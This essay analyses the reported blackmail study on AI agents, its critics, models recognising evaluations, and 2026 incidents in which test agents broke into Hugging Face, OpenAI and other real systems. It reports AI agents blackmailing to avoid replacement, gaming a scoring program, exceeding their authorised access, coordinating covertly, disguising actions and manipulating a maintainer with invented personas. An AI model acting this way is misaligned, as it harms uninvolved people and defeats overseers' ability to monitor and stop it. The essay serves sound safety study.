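Summerfield and colleagues first complained about anecdotes, such as the widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the web browsing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) adds that the prompt told GPT-4 to hire a human, and that the researchers gave it a false name and a credit card. The blackmail study does much better on this point because it reported rates across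 many runs and released its code. But as far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, it hadn't been formally peer reviewed, and neither had the other studies they reviewed.

Their second complaint, about missing controls, is only partly right here. The researchers did compare runs with and without a threat, but Summerfield and colleagues also wanted a comparison in which the model faces the same conflict in a harmless story. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert may switch between that dessert and another it learns is better, and nobody would see that as dangerous. The lack of such a comparison is a good objection to experiments in which a model is told both to finish a task and to shut itself down. It is a weaker objection to the blackmail study. Threatening to reveal someone's affair is harmful, unlike recommending the wrong dessert, and the study measured whether the model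 would refuse to do something harmful to reach its goal.

They also objected to language that attributes beliefs and desires to models, and quoted the study's claim that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". An actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, and the performance doesn't predict how the actor behaves at home. The researchers had made a stronger claim in a line that Nolan quotes: "Models didn't stumble into misaligned behavior accidentally; they calculated it as the optimal path." Their evidence was the chain of thought, but Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that such text may reflect only part of the process that produces a model's answer.

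The choice of words matters because a model with a lasting desire to survive should behave similarly whenever someone threatens to replace it, while a model playing a part should behave differently depending on the story. The reversed rankings in the two scenarios fit role-playing better, although they don't prove it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it must survive to achieve its other goals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called this a very old argument and denied that intelligence works that way. A person sent to fetch coffee, she said, doesn't start by gathering all the world's resources so that nothing can stop them. The blackmail study can't settle this dispute. The models were given an explicit goal and read in the emails that their replacement would end it,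 so they barely had to work out the link between survival and the goal themselves.

### Was the story written to produce the crime?

Summerfield and colleagues' most serious charge was that researchers wrote a scenario that encouraged unethical behaviour and then reported that behaviour as a finding. They noted that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Willison found the study's code entertaining and noticed that someone had labelled one change to it "better murder prompt".

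Critics are right that the researchers refined the prompt until it produced blackmail. That doesn't make the result fake, just as a software exploit isn't fake because its writer adjusted the code until it worked. But it does affect what the success rate means. A 96% blackmail rate on such a prompt is like an exploit's success rate on a machine that its writer chose.

The number of real cases would depend on other quantities as well:

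expected cases = N × s × b

N is the number of times companies run such agents, s is the share of runs in which an agent faces a situation like the test, and b is the chance that it then commits blackmail. If there were ten million runs and one in a million resembled the test, there would be ten such situations. A model with b at 96% would then produce about ten cases of blackmail, and one with b at 1% would probably produce none. If one run in a thousand resembled the test, there would be 10,000 such situations, and even the second model would produce about 100 cases.

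These figures are invented. The researchers estimated b for a few prompts and didn't try to estimate s, which they thought was low. Even b might be lower in a more ordinary situation where the model had other options. This is why Summerfield and colleagues wrote that the study "tells us relatively little" about how common such behaviour would be in the real world.

### What a staged failure can still show

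The usual reply is that the experiment was a proof of concept, not an estimate of how often models blackmail people. A single clear case is enough to refute the claim that safety training always prevents blackmail. The study similarly concluded that current training "does not reliably prevent" such behaviour.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the reply and said that even a worst case has to be repeatable, because one bad call by a tennis player might be cheating or a mistake. The blackmail result meets this standard within its own scenario, since several models produced blackmail in most runs.

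They also considered the argument that people should accept weaker evidence when a catastrophe is possible, and rejected it because it invites groupthink. But people can decide to act without overstating the evidence. As with software warnings, an easy precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely danger, and here a company could require a person to approve an agent's emails before they are sent. The blackmail study advised developers to be careful about giving models both large amounts of information and the power to take important actions without monitoring.

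Another reply is that tests like this find problems while they are still easy to fix. *Good Models, Bad Choices* said that needing a skilled team to elicit blackmail was a sign that current models were safe, and described the failures as corner cases. That is too reassuring, because the difficulty of finding a failure on purpose doesn't determine how often people will run into it by accident, and few companies had yet given an AI agent free use of their email.

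The best evidence for this reply comes from what Anthropic learned afterwards. *Teaching Claude why*, which the company published in May 2026, describes two theories about the cause of the blackmail. Claude's later training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or the behaviour might have come from the initial training on text and survived because the later training did too little to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the second explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that could send email.

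Although the executive's affair was fictional, this gap in the training was real. It could have affected any task in which Claude used tools, including tasks nobody had thought to test.

In a post on X quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic blamed the model's behavior on "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". This explanation is close to the critics' view, because if the model had learned from fiction how a threatened AI behaves, the test prompted it to play a familiar role. But blackmail can harm its target even if the model is playing a role. Mitchell, who sees such systems as role-playing, told Quanta Magazine that one with access to someone's bank account "could still have catastrophic effects".

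### From 96% to zero

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. Its account of how it achieved these scores also gives reason for caution in interpreting them.

Anthropic first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the test, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the model also discussed its values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. It then got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Because these examples were very different from the test, the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles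 Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A model can pass the blackmail test without becoming much safer in other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar artificial temptations, its blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from its training.

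Outside researchers have had trouble reproducing the blackmail with newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used the blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios to test a prompting method meant to improve models' ethical reasoning. Every model clearly refused to leak the company's files. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused or hedged, and many of the hedges looked like refusals cut off by the length limit. Because there was no bad behaviour to reduce, the experiment couldn't show whether the method worked. The paper concluded that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

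This result doesn't contradict the original rates, because the models were different, just as an exploit's failure on patched software doesn't disprove the original flaw. But a patch usually removes a particular defect that people can inspect, whereas training changes a model's behaviour in ways nobody can fully trace. After a year of publicity, the blackmail scenario may also be too familiar to reveal much about a new model.

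*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by some of the original researchers, describes new staged scenarios in which models secretly altered an experiment they had objected to, helped a user hide fraud, mislabelled data or coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers stress that these are "not real-world incidents". They deliberately looked for failures and adapted the details to particular models, so they warn that a low failure rate may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would have triggered the failure.

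They also took several of the precautions Summerfield and colleagues had recommended. They reported how often each behaviour occurred, showed the uncertainty, examined variations of the same case and published the transcripts. One of the authors works at the same institute as the critics.

### When a model recognises the test

The perfect scores have another weakness. In a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card that Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to publish full results for the blackmail, murder and financial-crime tests. The model had often called these scenarios tests, and the company did "not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in the extreme situations the tests were supposed to imitate. Anthropic later counted its run of perfect scores from this model. That claim doesn't contradict the system card, but it omits an important reason for doubt.

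Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Summerfield and colleagues dislike the term. They argue that a model that can pick out transcripts of tests needn't know that it is in one, just as a program that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. The practical problem remains if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

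Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that it was being tested, or refused to answer, about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. A tester could discard those runs but would still miss any in which the model recognised the test without saying so. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company looked inside the model for signs of this unspoken recognition.

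It used a tool that splits the model's internal activity into features, patterns that respond to particular kinds of content. It then compared an early version of the model with the finished one. On the blackmail emails, the feature that had strengthened most responded to machine-generated text. The next responded to writing about AI safety and the Rationalist movement, an online community that often discusses the subject. Features for fake and fictional content had also strengthened. Compared with the earlier version, the finished model therefore represented the emails more as something a safety researcher had made up.

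Anthropic then used a technique called steering to weaken the internal signals linked to artificial scenarios while the model was running. In some tests the model misbehaved more often, mostly by going along with harmful requests, but even in the worst case it did no worse than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the model's improvement over those earlier models. The test may still make the model look safer than it is, although Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone and suspected that signs of a test simply make ethical principles more prominent.

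Recognising a test can also have the opposite effect. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), the model QwQ complied with 69.7% of hypothetical requests but only 36.2% of real ones. Steering the models towards recognising a test made them carry out more tasks of both kinds, perhaps because the consequences seemed unimportant. Steering them away from it had mixed effects.

A model that recognises a test might blackmail more than it otherwise would, because it is playing along with a story, or less, because it is trying to behave well. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more when it said the situation was real, which suggests that recognising a test leads to less blackmail. But asking a model whether it is being tested can affect its answer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of whether AI agents would help cover up crimes, added a sentence telling four models to say whether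 they were in a test. Claude Sonnet 4 always said it was, and GPT 5.2 did in seven runs out of ten, but the transcripts showed models treating the added sentence as a sign of a test. The results therefore don't show whether the models had recognised the original version as a test.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested, though with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

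### What the headlines left out

Much of the press coverage left out the conditions the researchers had stated. *Anthropic finds* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that "96% of top AI models" had chosen blackmail over shutdown, but the figure was the share of runs in which particular models did so. *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be* (Harvey, 2025) reported that every major model tested had done the same, which hides the difference between 96% and o4-mini's 1% in its modified test. The study had claimed only that models from every developer behaved like malicious insiders "in at least some cases", and it counted leaking secrets as well as blackmail. Entrepreneur's headline said the model "Will Likely Blackmail You" if you tried to shut it down, although few readers could have reproduced the test conditions.

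Nolan's article was better. Its headline gave the rate as "up to 96%", and the text explained that the researchers had limited the models' choices. But it gave DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, although three models had scored far lower in modified tests. The study's opening chart probably contributed to this mistake, because it showed only five of the 16 models, all at 79% or above, and referred readers to a later chart for the rest. iAfrica reported the low scores, but also wrote that most models had chosen blackmail "despite having potential alternatives", although the researchers had designed the story to remove most alternatives.

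The legal scholar Peter Salib accepted the results as a serious warning, but *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) made clear that the blackmail and deaths had happened in simulations. His title used "might", which is easier to defend than "will".

Coverage of the fix, by contrast, was too reassuring. In May 2026, heise wrote that the problem was "now considered solved". But Anthropic had written that fully aligning highly intelligent models remained unsolved, and that its checks couldn't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

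Quanta Magazine suspects that AI companies publish frightening stories about their products because such stories are excellent advertising. Anthropic had something to gain from attention, as SerNet and CTS Labs did. But unlike CTS Labs, it published what others needed to repeat the experiment, along with the facts that made its result less alarming. Margaritelli's post about CUPS had not mentioned that the attack required a print job. The blackmail study did state the equivalent conditions for its result, but other people omitted them when describing it.

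### Was the experiment overhyped?

One of the three complaints people make when they call a software flaw overhyped is that the claim is false. That complaint applies to the Air Force drone story but not to the blackmail study. The models did produce blackmail threats, and the controls showed that the prospect of being replaced or the conflict over goals made a difference.

The critics are right that many of the headlines were exaggerated. So was the study's remark that models "calculated" blackmail as the best option, because a chain of thought can't establish that much about a model's inner workings. The central finding wasn't exaggerated, because the study stated the conditions along with it from the start.

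The critics' remaining complaint was that nobody had seen the behaviour in real use. This was true in June 2025, and the researchers had said so themselves. But the lack of real cases was weak evidence of safety, because the test gave agents more access and less supervision than most companies then allowed. By the summer of 2026, agents had taken unauthorised actions outside tests, so people no longer had to rely on invented emails to judge the danger.

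## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026, and how far the comparison with software flaws holds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do it. The company and victim in the 2025 blackmail experiment were invented, but Hugging Face was a real company whose staff had to lock the agents out.

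### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each task names one software flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. It left out many of the safeguards in its public products to see what the models could do.

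According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave each other messages in a service they used for installing software, and reached the internet through the same service. Two people from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later studied the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

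The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and login credentials. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a cluster of linked research computers. In response to a security alert that day, OpenAI began stopping the tests.

The agents gained nothing from this effort. They had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

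OpenAI also missed chances to stop them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people handling the crash didn't know what the board meant, and by 8 July agents had set up a new one.

### What Anthropic and the British testers found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

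Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was unconnected to the exercise.

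The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but said it had never before seen an agent direct this kind of manipulation at real people.

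Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them. The nine Mythos runs were also not nine separate decisions to misbehave, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

### From September to November

In September, YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported that Australia was investigating an OpenAI agent that had opened nonpublic files and written other files to an internal government server.

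In October, a research company called Trajectory Labs gave agents the impossible job of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the real problem set. Epoch AI noticed and opened a "hotline" for agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November.

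AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* adds that nobody had told the agents to hack or impersonate anyone. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

The latest case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, did no damage. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

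| Tests run by | Conditions | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Fewer safeguards than in public products; many impossible tasks | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents | Intrusion into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from April | Public safeguards off; models wrongly told they had no internet access | 6 of 141,006 runs | Intrusions into three organisations |
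| AISI, July | Cyber filters off; internet access on purpose; some faulty instructions | 10 of 122 runs | Failed attempts, no harm found |
| Trajectory Labs, October | Built-in safeguards on; impossible task; told never to stop | About 40 agents in the first incident | Attempts to get into Epoch AI's systems |

All four events began as tests, so they don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. But the people affected had not agreed to take part, and the agents chose targets the testers had not picked. That puts these events somewhere between a staged demonstration and a failure in everyday use.

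### What the agents were after

Unlike the models in the blackmail study, the Hugging Face agents weren't trying to avoid being replaced. METR took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI model classify the goals in their written reasoning. For 97 of them, the goals included learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it, and this was the main goal for about 60.

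OpenAI gives a slightly different account, in which looking for solutions online was a primary driver. The two accounts are compatible, since 89 of the 100 agents also mentioned solutions or other agents' records. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test.

The agents showed little concern for their own survival. Some ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One message told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Several of these agents had already concluded that they couldn't pass, so they had less to lose than that term implies, but their behaviour was still close to the opposite of self-preservation.

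The records give more support to a related idea, which Melanie Mitchell disputed, that an agent with almost any goal will seek means that are useful for many goals. Of the 100 agents, 66 gave a broad interest in credentials or shared computers as a reason for joining. However, collecting access is normal in hacking, and these agents were taking a hacking test, so the result may not apply to agents with other tasks, such as booking flights.

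METR acknowledged that its findings relied heavily on an AI model. It had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential material, though METR said any important removals were marked in the text.

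The events of 2026 confirmed the study's more general finding, that safety training doesn't reliably stop a model from doing harm to reach a goal, but they did not confirm that models blackmail people to avoid replacement. The British case comes closest to the blackmail in the study, because an agent put dishonest pressure on a real person who stood in its way.

### A badly run test or a warning shot?

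Anthropic's own reading of its three incidents is the strongest support for the sceptics. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and instructions around a model. The models had orders to break into something and false information about where they were. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

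This is convincing for most of the runs, but less so for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that models which recognised a real target kept going because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it mentions this reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming the setup, which is easier to fix than the model.

Others drew similar conclusions about the Hugging Face breach. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasised gaps in monitoring and missed warnings. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. On this view, OpenAI gave impossible tasks to persistent hacking software, removed some of its restraints and failed to monitor it.

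That account leaves out what the agents wrote. Many noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." METR searched all the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none did so. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed just as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

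OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Hindustan Times summit in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily occur in financial markets. He said the agents had taken control of a large part of OpenAI, but OpenAI's account mentions one research cluster, and its staff began shutting down the tests on the day they noticed. A United Nations panel has described loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for more than a week, but it could still stop them.

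Russell's more important point holds despite the exaggeration, because being able to stop the agents didn't help OpenAI until someone noticed them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected its models either.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. The phrase usefully explains the danger without supposing that the agents are hostile. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was also careful, writing after the first two disclosures that they didn't establish an industry pattern, but did establish "that the risk is no longer hypothetical".

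### Five questions about the blackmail experiment

The questions used earlier to judge software flaws need only small changes to suit a staged experiment on an AI model. How contrived are the conditions? How reliably does the behaviour appear? Do those conditions arise in ordinary use? What harm would follow? Will the obstacles last?

The situation at OpenAI was much more ordinary than the highly contrived blackmail scenario, and nobody had designed it as a temptation. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents in offices will also get impossible tasks when a file is missing or a password has expired. But impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehaviour, because some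 of the British agents misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

How often AI agents misbehave depends so much on their surroundings that a single percentage can't describe it. Blackmail rates reached up to 96% on one prompt, but the rates of unauthorised actions in 2026 ranged from 21% of Mythos 5's runs at the British institute to about one run in 23,500 at Anthropic. At OpenAI, only a small share of the agents found the message board.

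People disagree most about whether these actions would happen in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic says that its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. If so, customers were much safer than the test results suggest. The Gemini agents fit this conclusion less well, because their built-in safeguards were on. They had also been told never to stop, but a frustrated customer could easily give the same instruction. AI companies have less protection than their customers, because they run new models internally before the public safeguards are in place.

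The harm so far has been real but limited. The worst of Anthropic's incidents exposed several hundred rows from a company's database. Blackmail would have been worse for its victim, and an agent with access to payments or hospital systems could do more damage than any of these incidents did.

The main obstacles in June 2025 were that few companies gave agents much freedom and that agents weren't very capable. Neither was likely to last. A year later, OpenAI's agents got through the company's barriers by finding previously unknown flaws. In the British case, the last obstacle was a suspicious maintainer, and the institute said the margin had sometimes been narrow.

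Someone who asked these questions in 2025 could reasonably have predicted that actual blackmail would be rare, and none of the 2026 incidents involved any. But they would have been wrong to conclude that agents were safe. Dave Aitel saw the same mistake in the jokes about Badlock, when people dismissed one awkward attack and forgot the class of attacks it belonged to.

A much less frightening demonstration from about a decade earlier was the better guide. Researchers had trained an AI to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. OpenAI now cites this as an early example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, and counts reward hacking among the causes of the Hugging Face attack. Like the first MD5 collisions, the boat's behaviour seemed to be a curiosity until the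 same weakness appeared where it could do serious harm.

### Where an AI model differs from a software flaw

A software flaw does nothing until somebody decides to use it, and most flaws go unused because attackers would gain too little from them. This protection is weaker against an AI agent, which may act without any human attacker, and that is a reason for more concern. The Hugging Face agents, for example, spent days on something that couldn't raise their scores, whereas a thief would have stopped after taking the flags.

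The unusual conditions that a failure needs are also less likely to arise without a human attacker. A criminal who needs them will arrange them, by hacking a printer or luring someone to a website. An agent that misbehaves by accident has to come across them by chance, and few agents will ever read an email revealing that the person planning to replace them is having an affair. Contrived conditions are therefore more reassuring for an AI model than for a software flaw, unless someone creates them on purpose or they are common in ordinary use, as broken tasks are.

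Scale makes matters worse, because even very rare behaviour will turn up somewhere in millions of runs, and tests are poor at ruling it out. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the probability of n clean runs at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, where p is the true rate. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and it would take about three million clean runs to show that it is below one in a million. The other models in the British exercise had 44 clean runs, so their true rate could still be almost 7%.

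OpenAI's hundredfold reduction looks less comforting in this light. Suppose one run in 100 misbehaves in a test. Normal safeguards would cut that to one in 10,000, which still means 100 cases in every million similar runs. (The starting figure is invented.)

The formula also assumes that runs don't influence each other, but at Hugging Face they did. One agent's request for help drew in hundreds of others, and some agents dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead. Software flaws can also let harm spread, as the WannaCry worm showed, but a worm only repeats what its author wrote, while these agents divided up the work and improved on each other's methods.

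Evidence of unauthorised actions by AI agents is easier to find than evidence of an attack like Spectre, which may leave no trace. Developers can record everything an agent did, along with its written reasoning, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is a good reason for less concern, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so it may do less well on an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. Also, about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained actions that agents had disguised. The disguised actions were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents meant to fool the scoring program rather than people, but better disguises would be harder to find.

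Developers also replace their leading models within months, much faster than most software flaws disappear. Heartbleed was still on many devices three years after the patch was released. OpenAI could switch off the research model behind the attack and restrict access to it. Nobody can do that with a model whose files are already public, and OpenAI expects such models to reach similar abilities soon.

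This turnover makes old results unreliable. A demonstration from 2025 may exaggerate how often a current model would misbehave and underestimate the consequences if it did. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of its three that stopped, which may be a sign of progress, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. But newer models can also do things that earlier ones could not, so misbehaviour that was once impossible or harmless can now happen or do harm.

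There is often no exact patch for a model's misbehaviour. OpenAI closed one route when it rebuilt its software service in July, but agents found another within days. OpenAI is now training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unknown agents, but it can't identify where in a model the old tendency was.

Training can also cause new problems. OpenAI suspects that the agent wrote the email-copying scripts because of training meant to help models resist prompt injections (hidden instructions that outsiders plant in what a model reads). But training sometimes does more than a patch could. Training on Anthropic's examples of ethical advice reduced blackmail in a scenario unlike them, while a fix for one software flaw almost never removes an unrelated one. For now, the uncertainty is a reason for more concern, because developers who can't inspect the repair have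 to rely on tests, which models sometimes recognise.

Simple barriers work even on models whose motives nobody can explain, as long as the agents can't get past them. AISI has begun to restrict its agents' internet access and to watch tests as they run, and a maintainer who reads code before accepting it can stop a dishonest contributor, whether human or AI. These precautions are closer to mitigations than to patches, because they limit the harm without fixing its cause.

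Judging software flaws also depends on public records of earlier flaws and attacks, and AI has nothing comparable yet. An independent researcher could rebuild one of the AMD exploits, but METR wasn't able to question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the most serious. Those logs would also need to count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic published that count for its review, but nobody can calculate a base rate without the same count from the other companies.
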